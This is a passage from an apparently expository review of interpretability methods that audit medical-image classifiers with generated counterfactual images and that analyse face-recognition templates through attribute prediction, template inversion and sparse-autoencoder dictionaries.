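A slide is too large to process at once, so the researchers cut it into tiles of 512 × 512 pixels. An encoder reduces each tile to a list of 512 numbers, z, and a diffusion model turns z back into a tile. During training, the computer adds random noise to a tile, and the diffusion model learns to predict that noise from the noisy tile and z. Once trained, the model can start from noise and remove a little at a time until it produces a tile that fits z.

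The classifier combines the lists for many of a patient's tiles into a score for instability. To alter one tile, the computer first works out d, the gradient of the score with respect to the tile's 512 numbers. It then changes the numbers:

ẑ = z + α × 512 × d

Here ẑ is the new list, and α controls the size of the change. Suppose one of the numbers has a gradient of 0.01, meaning that raising it by 1 would raise the score by 0.01. With α = 0.04, that number increases by 0.04 × 512 × 0.01, or about 0.2. A number with a gradient of −0.02 decreases by about 0.4. To make a tile look less like instability, the computer uses the gradient of the score for the opposite class.

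Finally, the diffusion model generates a new tile from ẑ. It starts from the noise pattern that would have reproduced the original tile, so details that don't depend on the changed numbers stay much the same. The researchers repeated this with α set to 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, which gives experts a series of gradually changing tiles.

In one study, researchers altered the five tiles that contributed most to each slide's result, one at a time, and recorded the classifier's prediction for the altered tile alone. A change in a tile's predicted class doesn't show that the patient's diagnosis would change, because the diagnosis also depends on the other tiles.

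### Changing one thing at a time

All 512 numbers can change at once, so an altered tile may have less mucus, tidier glands and a different colour. An expert can't tell by looking which of these changes affected the score. StylEx, a method from *Explaining in Style* (2021), is designed to separate them.

StylEx builds on a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to draw images that a second network, the discriminator, can't distinguish from real ones. The kind of GAN it uses has thousands of internal controls, and many of them change a single visible property. But a GAN that learns only from images may never learn to draw the subtle signs that matter to a particular classifier. StylEx therefore has the generator make a copy of each training image and penalises it if the classifier's answer changes:

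penalty = p′ × ln(p′ / p) + (1 − p′) × ln((1 − p′) / (1 − p))

p is the classifier's probability of disease for the original image, and p′ is its probability for the copy. If both are 0.9, the penalty is zero. If the copy has lost a sign of disease and p′ drops to 0.6, the penalty is about 0.31. The generator also takes the classifier's output as an input, which helps link its controls to the classifier's decision.

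In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024) applied StylEx to eye photographs and chest X-rays. They turned each control up and down by a fixed amount and counted the images for which the classifier's probability changed by more than 0.15. They dropped controls with inconsistent effects and kept the most influential ones, which they call attributes. Experts then viewed each attribute separately, in an animation that switches between more and less of it.

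Changing one feature at a time makes it harder for a striking change to distract experts from a subtle one, but it can miss features that affect the classifier only in combination. If a classifier calls an X-ray abnormal only when two signs are present, adding either sign alone to a healthy X-ray might not change the result. A diffusion method like MoPaDi can change both together.

The choice of generative model also depends on the images. GANs work well on standardised images such as chest X-rays but can perform poorly on ordinary skin photographs, where the lighting, distance and background vary. Žigutytė and colleagues argue that diffusion models are more stable to train and produce better images, although each dataset needs a new model.

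### Asking dermatologists what changed

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) audited five melanoma classifiers. Two were from phone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. ModelDerm was an earlier version of a classifier that later received approval in Europe. The other two, DeepDerm and SIIM-ISIC, were reconstructions of a well-known academic classifier and of a competition winner.

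For each photograph, a GAN generated one version that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. The dermatologists compared these two versions with each other, not with the original. If the generator slightly blurred every image, both versions would be blurry, so the dermatologists would not mistake the blur for evidence of melanoma.

The researchers shuffled the image pairs from all five classifiers together, and two board-certified dermatologists reviewed them independently without knowing which version was which. For each pair, the dermatologists said which version looked more like melanoma, then described every difference they saw. They used their own words for the first 100 pairs. The researchers grouped similar descriptions into a list, and for the remaining pairs the dermatologists could pick from the list or add something new.

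Reviewing twenty pairs took about half an hour. The final set had 960 pairs, from 192 photographs and five classifiers, so a dermatologist would need about 24 hours to review them all. That is a lot of specialist time, but naming every feature in a large dictionary would take far longer.

The most common difference was darker pigment in the mole, which the dermatologists noted in most pairs. Darker pigment usually pushed the classifiers' predictions toward malignant, as it would a dermatologist's. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images (those taken through a dermatoscope), which it hadn't been trained on. Three classifiers also responded to atypical pigment networks, and SIIM-ISIC responded to a blue-whitish veil. Both features are on the seven-point checklist.

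Other differences were outside the mole. Hair in dermoscopic images pushed the classifiers towards a benign prediction, and prominent skin grooves did the same for two of them. Brown spots on the surrounding skin pushed some classifiers towards melanoma and others away from it. The spots could carry some medical information, since they can be a sign of sun exposure, a risk factor for melanoma. But the researchers found no guidelines that use them to diagnose it. Making the image pinker also changed the predictions, and it's hard to think of a good medical reason for that.

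In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference, and it consistently shifted the classifiers' output toward malignant. It was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, which was trained only on light skin. The classifiers may treat dark skin as a sign of cancer, or they may respond to dim lighting or camera settings, which the generator doesn't separate from skin tone. DeGrave and colleagues consider both possibilities worrying, since cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

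The number of image pairs in which dermatologists notice a difference is only a rough guide to how much that difference affects the network's diagnosis. Darkening a mole may be easier for a generator than drawing a new pigment network, and dermatologists may overlook a faint change that has a large effect.

The researchers also measured how often the dermatologists and the classifiers agreed on which version looked more malignant, using Cohen's kappa:

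κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a classifier and the dermatologists agree on 80% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, κ is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. For ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, κ was negative, so agreement was worse than chance. Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists, even though other classifiers were more accurate. None of the five classifiers did well on a separate set of photographs with more varied skin tones and rarer conditions. A classifier can apparently respond to much the same signs as a dermatologist and still be bad at recognising melanoma.

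### Asking a panel why it matters

The dermatologists described what changed, and the researchers compared those descriptions with the medical literature. Lang and colleagues, at Google, focused more on explaining why an attribute might help a classifier. Clinicians first described each attribute. Social scientists, epidemiologists and engineers then added possible explanations, and the whole panel met to discuss them.

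The study covered eight classification tasks. Three used photographs of the front of the eye to predict cataracts, low haemoglobin and poorly controlled blood sugar. Three used photographs of the retina to predict sex, smoking and high blood pressure. Two used chest X-rays to predict race and whether anything was abnormal.

Experts already knew that some of the attributes were relevant, which makes these attributes useful checks on the method. The cataract classifier responded to the spoke-shaped opacities that ophthalmologists look for, and the smoking classifier responded to wider retinal veins, which earlier research had linked to smoking.

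The classifier for low haemoglobin responded to paler blood vessels in the eye, a known sign of anaemia, but also to thicker eyeliner. Women have lower haemoglobin on average and wear more eyeliner, so the panel suspected that the classifier was using makeup to identify women. Thicker eyeliner also raised the predicted probability that the patient was female, which supported this suspicion.

The clinicians expected a pale ring around the cornea to raise the predicted probability of high blood sugar, because both become more common with age, but the ring lowered it. The photographs came from a screening programme that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the panel concluded that the older patients who remained were probably healthier than usual. An ophthalmologist couldn't have learned about the referrals from the photographs.

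The panel also linked darker chest X-rays, which the classifier tended to call abnormal, to portable machines. Hospitals often use these at the bedside for patients too ill to stand, and the exposure varies more. A classifier that relies on exposure may partly be detecting that a doctor already considered the patient seriously ill. (The paper's results describe the darker images as overexposed, but its abstract refers to underexposure.)

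These explanations need checking because people can think of a plausible one for almost any attribute. The race classifier was less likely to predict that a patient was Black when the collarbones sat higher relative to the lungs, as they often do in bedside X-rays. This fits the dataset, where bedside X-rays made up 69% of the X-rays of Black patients and 76% of those of White patients. The panel had expected bedside X-rays to be more common among Black patients, which would have produced the opposite pattern.

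But this can explain only a small part of the classifier's performance. Knowing only whether an X-ray was taken at the bedside, you could distinguish Black from White patients with an AUC of about 0.535. The classifier's AUC was 0.961.

In a summary of the work, Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) write that a panel can judge an association to be known, known but in need of more statistical study, new and worth investigating, or probably the result of confounding or some other bias. Paler eyelid margins, which raised the predicted probability of high blood sugar, were a possible new finding. They might reflect changes in the eyelid's oil glands, which are more common in people with diabetes. However, the classifier's AUC was 0.70, below the target of about 0.8 that the researchers had set to make sure a classifier had learned something worth explaining.

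The panel discussed 15 of the 42 attributes that passed the automatic selection. One expert in each field chose these 15, partly by whether the change looked physiologically plausible. This is a sensible way to look for new biology, but it could exclude the shortcuts that an audit should find.

### Giving pathologists a checklist

Žigutytė and colleagues had three board-certified pathologists review 52 series of tiles for the microsatellite classifier. The series came from two tiles for each of 26 patients, half of whom had high microsatellite instability. Each series ran from the original tile on the left to the most altered one on the right, and the pathologists ticked the features they saw in each of those two tiles.

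When the generator moved tiles towards high instability, the glands disappeared, solid sheets of cells became more prominent, and mucus increased. Moving tiles the other way made the glands more organised and reduced the mucus. Cell-counting software also found more immune cells in the tiles altered towards instability. These changes agree with what pathologists already knew about such tumours.

The agreement is encouraging, but the pathologists used a checklist of expected features, which makes agreement more likely. They couldn't tick an odd colour or a scanner artefact if it wasn't on the list, whereas DeGrave's dermatologists could write down anything they noticed. The pathologists also saw the tiles in a fixed order, so they could tell which one was altered.

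The percentages for each feature are generous too, because a feature counts as present if at least one of the three pathologists ticked it. If each pathologist wrongly ticked a feature 10% of the time, independently of the others, 27% of the tiles without the feature would count as having it. The researchers therefore also report Cohen's kappa for each feature, averaged over the pairs of raters.

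In a smaller review of a breast cancer classifier, the two raters were far from full agreement. They described eight examples in which the generator changed lobular cancer to ductal cancer, the two most common types of breast cancer. The most consistent changes were darker nuclei, which both raters noted in five examples, and abnormal-looking cells, which both noted in four.

The microsatellite classifier was mediocre. Its AUC averaged 0.73 in cross-validation and was 0.67 on slides from 105 patients in another collection. Some drop was likely because those slides used frozen tissue, which looks different from the chemically preserved tissue in the training set. Žigutytė and colleagues treat the results mainly as an audit of what this classifier learned, rather than as new evidence about the disease. Even if pathologists recognise every change in the altered images, the classifier may still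 be too inaccurate to use.

### Realistic images can still mislead

To test whether the tiles looked real, Žigutytė and colleagues showed four raters (the three pathologists and a trainee) 150 real and 150 generated tiles from several tasks. The raters mistook 41.7% of the generated tiles for real ones. They could still tell the difference to some extent, since they correctly identified the other 58.3% as generated and all four were more accurate on the real tiles.

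Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, produced more convincing images. Their method adds noise to a retinal photograph, stopping halfway to pure noise. A diffusion model then removes the noise in steps. At each step, a classifier's gradient pushes the image towards the target diagnosis, and a penalty keeps it close to the original.

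Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers tried to pick out the generated image from sets of three, two of which were real photographs. They succeeded 36.3% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. When the generated images came from an older method that doesn't use a diffusion model, the ophthalmologists picked them out 90.4% of the time.

Ilanchezian and colleagues also tested whether the changes made medical sense. Five ophthalmologists judged whether photographs showed diabetic retinopathy that needed a referral, and they were right for 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the generated ones. The test used only 20 photographs of each kind, and the researchers had picked generated ones that most people in the first test had taken for real. The statistical uncertainty is also large. If the true accuracy on real photographs is 81%, the result is compatible with an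 accuracy of about 64% to 88% on generated ones.

Even a realistic image could misrepresent the classifier. A generator could add convincing lesions because its training images contain many of them, whether or not the classifier uses them. DeGrave and colleagues found a weakness of this kind in the method they adapted. Its discriminator compared each generated image with real images that the classifier had given the target answer. If photographs classified as malignant often included a ruler, the generator could learn to add rulers to make its malignant versions look typical, even if the classifier did not use them. They changed the discriminator to compare generated images with all real images, which removes the reward for adding rulers.

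A less obvious problem with the retinal study is that part of what ophthalmologists see in the altered images comes from a second, less accurate classifier (74% balanced accuracy, compared with 81%). When the ordinary classifier guided the generator by itself, the changes to healthy eyes were often too faint to notice. The researchers therefore added a classifier trained to resist tiny changes designed to fool it, because its gradients produce clearly visible lesions. They combined the two by keeping the second classifier's gradient within a certain angle of the first one's. If the ordinary classifier does respond to changes that people can't see, the images won't show them.

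The penalty for departing from the original photograph also affects what experts see. At the setting the researchers chose, 14% of the diseased photographs still didn't count as healthy after the changes. With a much weaker penalty, the lesions disappeared, but the generator also redrew the blood vessels, making some straighter and less spotty. That might be a real sign of recovery that the classifier uses, or a side effect of the weaker penalty.

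Generators can also omit signs of disease. The retinal generator rarely drew the large haemorrhages or laser scars of advanced disease, probably because the training set had few examples. In the earlier TCAV study of diabetic retinopathy, laser scars, among other concepts, scored high for the most advanced grade. An ophthalmologist who relied only on this generator's images could miss a classifier's dependence on those scars.

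It isn't always clear whether the generator or the classifier is responsible when an altered image lacks an expected change. Ilanchezian and colleagues also altered cross-sectional scans of the retina. When the generator turned diseased scans into healthy ones, it removed the fluid-filled cavities but left the retina too thick. Ophthalmologists picked out these scans two thirds of the time. The researchers suggest that the generator may be bad at large structural changes, or that the classifier may rely on texture rather than thickness. If the classifier doesn't use thickness, the unrealistic scan accurately reflects what the classifier uses, and a generator that corrected the thickness would hide a flaw in the classifier.

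In a lung cancer study by Žigutytė and colleagues, the classifier assigned 98.8% of the altered tiles to the other cancer type at α = 0.06, but some tiles reclassified from squamous cell carcinoma to adenocarcinoma kept features typical of squamous cancer. The researchers suspect that the classifier relied more on other features. One test would be to alter the remaining squamous features directly and check whether the classifier's prediction changes.

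### Checking the changes in other ways

Some changes can be made without a generator. DeGrave and colleagues used a standard formula to shift the colours of 20,260 dermoscopic images. Making the images pinker shifted DeepDerm's predictions towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, as the dermatologists' descriptions had suggested. The largest effect of any colour shift was a 0.17 drop in DeepDerm's output. These results are strong evidence that the classifiers respond to colour balance, which can change with the lighting or the camera. No such formula exists for adding an atypical pigment network to a mole without changing anything else.

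Researchers can also test the altered images on other classifiers, since a generator might find a change that fools only the classifier that guided it. Žigutytė and colleagues trained three more microsatellite classifiers, each using a different pathology foundation model to process the tiles. As α increased, the predictions of all three moved in the intended direction, so the changes didn't affect only the original classifier. But all the classifiers had learned from the same patients. If one hospital had supplied many of the unstable tumours and used a darker stain, every classifier could have learned to associate dark staining with instability.

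Many of the altered tiles had visibly changed colour, which the researchers attribute to differences between the hospitals that supplied the slides. They had deliberately left the colours uncorrected to study this problem.

To find out how much the colour mattered, they made two hybrids of each original and altered tile. One had the original tissue structure with the altered tile's stain, and the other had the altered structure with the original stain. The stain's share of the change in the classifier's score is the average of its effect on the original structure and its effect on the altered structure:

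stain share = ½ × [(stain only − original) + (both − structure only)]

Suppose the original tile scores −4, the tile with only a new stain scores −3, the tile with only a new structure scores 3, and the tile with both scores 5. The new stain raises the score by 1 with the original structure and by 2 with the new structure, so its share is the average, 1.5. The structure's share, calculated the same way, is 7.5, and the two shares add up to the full change of 9, from −4 to 5.

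Across 108 patients, altering tiles towards high instability raised the score by a median of 8.9. Changes in tissue structure contributed a median of 7.4 and changes in stain 1.1 (medians don't have to add up). Structure contributed more than stain in every patient, so the classifier wasn't simply recognising each hospital's colours.

The stain's share is still not negligible, because if the score behaves like a logarithm of the odds, an increase of 1.1 triples the odds, which could change the answer for a borderline patient. The split between stain and structure is approximate, since the method for transferring stains may also alter some of the structure. It also covers only the colour changes that the generator made. Slides from a new hospital could differ much more in colour, which could increase the stain's effect.

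These checks can help show that a classifier responds to a visible change, but not that the change is a sign of disease. To test whether paler eyelid margins are a sign of diabetes, ophthalmologists would have to grade the eyelids of new patients without knowing their blood sugar, then see whether the grades are related to blood sugar among people of the same age and sex. Lang and colleagues' panel also wanted to rule out makeup, medication and environmental irritants, which could make eyelids look paler even without diabetes.

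## What a face template encodes

The networks that read X-rays and tissue slides learned from medical labels, but a face-recognition network usually learns only which photographs show the same person. Ideally, its template would be the same list of numbers for every photograph of a person, whatever the lighting, expression or hairstyle. Real templates contain much more than identity, as researchers first found by training a second network to read them.

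### Predicting attributes from templates

In *Beyond Identity*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) computed templates with two widely used networks, FaceNet (128 numbers per face) and ArcFace (512). They trained a classifier to predict attributes such as "wearing hat" from the template alone. Forty of the attributes came from CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, and 73 came from a second collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW).

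Accuracy here means balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on faces with the attribute and on faces without it, so guessing gives 50%. Of the 113 attributes, 39 were easy to predict, with an accuracy above 90%. Another 35 passed 90% only on the half of the predictions that the classifier was most confident about, and the remaining 39 didn't pass it even on that half. These counts seem to use the better of the two networks for each attribute, usually FaceNet.

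Some of the results that Terhörst and colleagues report for CelebA are:

| Attribute | Kind | FaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | demographic | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| Young | demographic | 85.5% | 83.6% |
| Eyeglasses | changeable | 97.3% | 90.6% |
| Wearing hat | changeable | 95.4% | 92.8% |
| No beard | changeable | 92.1% | 90.8% |
| Smiling | changeable | 80.1% | 71.7% |
| Big nose | structural | 77.4% | 75.8% |
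| Pointy nose | structural | 71.7% | 69.3% |
| Narrow eyes | structural | 66.5% | 60.7% |
| Oval face | structural | 63.4% | 61.9% |

This is almost the reverse of what a system for identifying people should do, because people take off hats and glasses, while the shape of their nose stays much the same for years.

The templates may still encode information about noses despite the low scores. The researchers point out that the pattern may be too complex for the classifier, or the training data may be inadequate. The labels are probably also part of the problem, since people can easily agree on whether someone is wearing a hat but not on whether a nose is pointy.

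A high score can also come from a correlated attribute. FaceNet scored 92.8% for lipstick, but in CelebA the people wearing lipstick are mostly women. Suppose that in a group of 50 women and 50 men, 40 women and no men wear lipstick. A classifier that recognised only sex would label all 50 women as wearers. It would be right about all 40 wearers and 50 of the 60 others, for a balanced accuracy of 92%. The template might therefore contain very little about lipstick itself.

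### Units that respond to parts of a face

In *Interpreting Face Inference Models using Hierarchical Network Dissection*, Teotia, Lapedriza and Ostadabbas (2021) examined individual units in face networks. They started from Network Dissection, which labels each unit with the concept whose outlined region overlaps most with the unit's activation. This method is hard to apply to faces because a smile, lipstick and an open mouth all occupy the same pixels, and age has no specific location.

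The dictionary has 38 local concepts, such as eyeglasses and a pointy nose, and 12 global ones, which are categories of apparent age, gender, ethnicity and skin tone. For a local concept, the method uses overlap to find the part of the face a unit responds to. It then compares how strongly the unit activates for the concepts in that part.

For a global concept, the method ranks all the images by how strongly they activate the unit, multiplies each image's rank by its activation, and averages the results for each group. A unit counts as "female" if women's average divided by the sum of women's and men's averages is above 0.55. This threshold is low, since a unit roughly reaches it when women's faces activate it 11% more strongly than men's and rank 11% higher. Women's average is then about 1.11 × 1.11 = 1.23 times men's, and their share is 1.23 / 2.23, or 0.55.

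FaceNet had units for most of the local concepts, and many of its units were biased towards particular ages, genders, ethnicities or skin tones. A network trained on a much smaller dataset had units for far fewer local concepts. In most of the networks, more units matched the cheeks than any other part of the face, and very few matched the nose. The method may partly explain this, since a unit can overlap with a large area more easily than with a small one.

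Some units had ambiguous names. One unit in a gender classifier overlapped most with stubble, but it scored higher for rosy cheeks when the method accounted for activation strength.

Teotia and colleagues also tested whether their method could find a shortcut they had planted. They trained gender classifiers on datasets in which the share of men wearing eyeglasses ranged from 50% to 100%, while the share of women wearing them fell from 50% to 0%. At the extreme, glasses predicted gender perfectly, and the network had more than three times as many eyeglasses units as the one trained on balanced data. The networks trained on intermediate datasets had about as many eyeglasses units as the balanced one, so counting those units alone would have revealed only the most extreme shortcut. However, as the bias grew, more of the intermediate networks' units responded to the area around the eyes.

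### How attributes arrange the templates

Whether two photographs match depends on the distance between their templates. Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025) measured these distances for five networks in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*. For one version of ArcFace, the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) on the LFW dataset was 0.290 between photographs of the same person and 0.996 between photographs of different people. The average similarities are therefore about 0.71 and 0, so the templates of two strangers are typically almost at right angles.

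The researchers then asked whether different people's templates are closer together when those people share an attribute. They took one photograph of each of 1,965 celebrities and compared the distances between pairs who share an attribute with the distances between pairs who don't. They measured the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For example, if 60% of same-sex pairs and 40% of mixed pairs are closer than some distance, the gap at that distance is 0.2.

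Most of CelebA's 40 attributes had a statistically significant effect. But every gap was well below 1, so no attribute divides the templates into separate clusters the way identity does.

The attributes with the largest effects tended to vary least between photographs of the same person (rank correlations of −0.57 to −0.66). Being male or bald rarely changes between photographs, but smiling does. This makes sense because training rewards the network for telling people apart, and stable attributes help with that. It is also compatible with hats and glasses being easy to predict, since a classifier can detect a small shift in the template if it is consistent.

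Leroy and colleagues measured consistency with what they call invariance energy:

E = average of (1 − v · v′)

Here v and v′ are the directions, each of length 1, in which two nearby templates of the same person move when an attribute changes slightly. The energy E is 0 if making the hair lighter moves every template the same way, and about 1 if it moves them in unrelated directions. For the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), E is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The researchers expect high energy for attributes that a network has learned to ignore, because training has compressed those differences in a disorderly way.

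The researchers tested the measure on synthetic faces from a generator with separate controls for age, pose, hair colour, lighting and expression, and also altered properties such as brightness directly. The networks were least sensitive to lighting and contrast and most sensitive to head angle and age. When the researchers trained two of the networks further on faces that varied in only one attribute, that attribute's energy rose more than it did after training on any of the others. This is good evidence that the measure tracks what a network ignores. But the measure uses only the direction of each movement, not its size, so an attribute that moved every template slightly in the same direction would look important.

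### Turning a template back into a picture

An examiner can't do much with a list of 512 numbers, but a second network, called a decoder, can turn the list into a picture. This is called template inversion. Much of the research on it concerns security, because an attacker who has stolen a template needs an image that the system will accept, whether or not it looks like the original photograph.

Križaj, Plesh and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Face Decoder*, wanted pictures that reveal what the template contains. They trained their decoder to make the rebuilt image x̂ resemble the original x in three ways:

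loss = |x − x̂|² + |∇x − ∇x̂|² + |φ(x) − φ(x̂)|²

The first term compares the pixels of the two images. The second compares the differences between neighbouring pixels, which keeps edges sharp. The third compares the activations the images produce in a layer of a face network. The full loss adds the same three terms again for the central area of the face.

The researchers left out a GAN's discriminator because it can introduce distortions that confuse the viewer. Without it, the decoded image tends to be blurry where the template lacks information. For example, if a pixel is white (1) in half of the photographs that fit a template and black (0) in the other half, the decoder gets the lowest average squared error by making the pixel grey (0.5).

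Pictures rebuilt from the templates of an older network, VGG-16, kept much of the original pose, accessories and background. These details had largely disappeared from pictures rebuilt from the templates of ResNet-50, which is more accurate on LFW (97.3%, compared with 95.3% for VGG-16). When something covered part of the face, it often appeared as hair, clothing or background in the VGG-16 pictures, but was mostly missing from the ResNet-50 ones. Templates from a network trained with ArcFace's method still produced pictures with recognisable pose, lighting, expression and glasses, even though that method is meant to make templates robust to such changes.

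Križaj and colleagues also averaged the templates of several photographs of one person. The picture produced from this average showed a well-lit face looking straight ahead with a neutral expression. Averaging had therefore cancelled out much of the variation between the photographs.

The decoder worked about as well when the researchers trained it only on photographs and their templates, without access to the face network's inner layers. An outside auditor could therefore inspect a commercial system's templates in the same way, if the vendor supplied enough templates.

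In *SCOUT*, Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026) used this decoder with Arc2Face, a diffusion model that generates photorealistic faces from ArcFace templates. A realistic face needs details that the template may not contain, so an examiner who noticed a mark on the cheek couldn't be sure it came from the template. Even a blurry decoder can fill gaps with likely guesses. If a template indicates an elderly man, the decoder may give him grey hair because most elderly men in its training data had it.

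### A dictionary for faces

A picture rebuilt from a template shows everything at once, while sparse autoencoders can break the template into separate features. Rot, Jutreša and colleagues applied them to two face networks, the convolutional AdaFace and the transformer SwinFace, in *FaceMINT*, a software library published in *Image and Vision Computing* in January 2026. Each autoencoder had a dictionary of 65,536 features for templates of 512 numbers.

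They compared four kinds of autoencoder: ordinary with an L1 penalty, top-k, gated and JumpReLU. A gated autoencoder decides separately which features are active and how strongly, so the L1 penalty doesn't lower the activations. JumpReLU sets every activation below a learned threshold to zero. Their baseline was principal component analysis, which re-expresses the templates along their directions of greatest variation. Each component was active for about half of the images, as was each number in the original templates, so the analysis didn't make the templates sparser.

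All four autoencoders rebuilt the templates almost perfectly, but some did little to simplify them. The average number of active features per face ranged from 200 to 301 for SwinFace and from 342 to 941 for AdaFace. The highest average came from the JumpReLU autoencoder, which used more active features to describe a template than the template has numbers. Seven of the eight AdaFace features that the paper names come from this autoencoder.

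Two of the researchers named features by independently looking at up to 256 of the images that most activated each one, and kept a name only if they agreed. They concentrated on features that were active for between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 images. The named features include infants, caricatures, baseball caps, bindis (marks worn on the forehead), large foreheads, older men with beards, and young Asian men.

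Rot and colleagues say that relatively few features had an obvious meaning. Features active for more than 10% of images hardly ever showed a pattern. This is a serious gap, because features that so many faces share may strongly affect how the network compares two ordinary people.

The researchers also asked 89 people, including nine self-described biometrics experts, to say in their own words what the top images for each of 11 features had in common. About 98% recognised the infants, 96% the covered mouths and 89% the bindis. Only 25% noticed the squinting, 19% the red cheeks and 17% the large foreheads. The experts did no better or worse than the others, as far as such a small group can show. The survey didn't test whether people trained to compare faces feature by feature would have noticed the foreheads.

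The researchers also checked the names by editing photographs. When they removed the beards from 16 pictures of older men, the average activation of the beard feature fell from 1.67 to 0. The templates before and after the edit had an average similarity of 0.73, far above AdaFace's match threshold of 0.25. Adding hair to bald men or removing caps, glasses or bindis gave similar results, with average similarities between 0.58 and 0.88.

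The researchers conclude that an edit typically switched off only the intended feature, because the number of active features usually fell by about one. But other features could have changed in strength or replaced one another without affecting that count. In the dictionary with the beard feature, the activations for an average face add up to about 1,834, so the beard feature's 1.67 is 0.09% of the total. Its loss alone is unlikely to have reduced the similarity to 0.73, which suggests that removing a beard changed many other features too.

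Some features may also respond partly to particular people. The 256 images that activated the bindi feature most showed only 41 people, one of whom appeared 92 times. Editing out the bindis reduced the feature's average activation from 1.73 to 0.39. The remaining activation might be a response to those people's faces, or to traces of the bindi that the editing left behind.

### Searching for features by description

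Looking through thousands of features by hand is slow, so SCOUT starts from a description instead. Todorov and colleagues fitted autoencoders to four face networks, using about 17 million templates. Each autoencoder has a dictionary of 8,192 features, about 32 of which are active per face.

This is much sparser than FaceMINT, but it loses more of the template. The average similarity between an original template and its reconstruction was between 0.77 and 0.83. At 0.77, about 40% of the template's squared length (1 − 0.77²) lies outside the direction of the reconstruction. The researchers accept this loss because they want a compact list of features to search, not a perfect copy, although the search can't find information that the dictionary leaves out.

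To look for baldness, they use the image-text model CLIP to score photographs against phrases such as "bald person" and "visible scalp" and opposing phrases such as "thick hair". They take the 1,024 photographs with the highest scores and the 1,024 with the lowest, and compute a selectivity score for each feature:

S = (share of the high-scoring images that activate the feature) − (share of the low-scoring images that activate it)

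If a feature is active for 800 of the bald people and 50 of the others, S is 0.78 − 0.05 = 0.73. The ten features with the highest selectivity go on to a second check, called concept agreement:

A = (top images that CLIP classifies as bald) / (all top images)

The top images are the 10,000 that activate the feature most, without repeated photographs of the same person. SCOUT keeps a feature if A is at least 80%.

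The second check is necessary because a feature can be selective for baldness while responding to something else, such as older men. Such a feature might be active for 70% of bald people and 5% of others, which gives a high S of 0.65. But if only 4,000 of its 10,000 top images show bald people, A is 40% and SCOUT rejects the feature.

CLIP provides the labels in both checks, and no facial examiner confirmed them. If CLIP labeled closely cropped hair as baldness, it would select the wrong examples and then score a feature that matched them as correct. The researchers used different phrases to measure the effects of editing a feature, which guards against a badly chosen phrase but not against a mistake CLIP makes with all of them. The advantage is speed, since testing a new concept takes less than five minutes after about a day of preparation for each network.

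### Editing one feature

Each SCOUT feature has a direction d in the original template space, so the researchers can strengthen the feature without editing a photograph:

x′ = (x + αd) / |x + αd|

Here x is the template, d has length 1, and α is the strength of the edit. Dividing by the length makes the new template's length 1 again.

Suppose x is (1, 0), d is (0, 1) and α is 1. Then x + αd is (1, 1), which has length 1.41. Scaling it to length 1 gives x′ = (0.71, 0.71), whose cosine similarity to x is 0.71. For any unit vectors x and d at right angles, including in 512 dimensions, the similarity is 1 / √(1 + α²), which is 0.93 when α is 0.4.

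An edit of strength 1 leaves a template with a similarity of 0.71 to the original, which is also the average that Leroy and colleagues found between two ordinary photographs of the same person. The edit therefore moves the template about as far as taking another photograph does.

The researchers measured the effect of an edit by decoding the new templates into pictures and scoring them with CLIP. At an edit strength of 0.4, the score for baldness rose by between 0.28 and 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the network. For one network, they decoded edits for four other concepts with both Deep Face Decoder and Arc2Face. The scores rose with both, so the changes probably weren't artifacts of a single decoder.

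They also tested whether edited templates still matched. For each pair of LFW photographs of the same person, they edited one template at strength 1 and left the other alone. They repeated this for every direction in the dictionary, using a threshold that accepts 1% of pairs of different people. Before the edits, the four networks rejected between 0.20% and 0.33% of the same-person pairs. The largest increase from any direction was 0.50 percentage points, from 0.23% to 0.73%. On LFW's standard set of 3,000 same-person pairs, that would be a rise from 7 rejected pairs to 22.

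A template can therefore encode baldness or glasses without any one such feature deciding a match. But much of this result follows from geometry. Suppose an edit of strength 1 moves the first photograph's template in a direction d at right angles to it, and the second photograph's template has no component in that direction. The edit multiplies the templates' similarity by 0.71, whatever d represents. A pair with a similarity of 0.6 drops to 0.42, still well above the 0.25 that Rot and colleagues give as AdaFace's threshold. Only pairs that started between 0.25 and 0.35 would stop matching. An edit in a random direction might lower similarity about as much as one in the baldness direction, but Todorov and colleagues don't report that comparison.

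The test also used a lenient threshold, which let through 1% of pairs of different people. That is 10,000 times the rate of a threshold that lets through one in a million, and a stricter threshold leaves less room for the similarity to fall. Real changes in appearance can also affect several features at once. If five features were added at strength 1, all at right angles to one another and to the template, the similarity to the original template would fall to 1 / √6, or 0.41. The pair that started at 0.6 would drop to about 0.24 and no longer match.

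False matches are a bigger concern, and the researchers don't report how the edits affected them. Suppose two strangers have a similarity of 0.1, and the second is bald, with a component of 0.3 in the baldness direction. Adding baldness to the first person's template raises the similarity to (0.1 + 0.3) / 1.41 = 0.28, enough for a match at a threshold of 0.25. A shared feature could raise the similarity of two strangers who already look alike above the threshold, even if it almost never changes whether two photographs of the same person match.

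Nor does adding a feature show whether an existing match depends on it. If two photographs of bald men match, an analyst would need to remove baldness from both templates and compare them again. Todorov and colleagues warn that moving a template backwards along a feature's direction doesn't necessarily produce the opposite of the feature, so even this test would need care. (Other methods try to explain a single match by working on the two photographs.)

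### Appearance, demographics and facial structure

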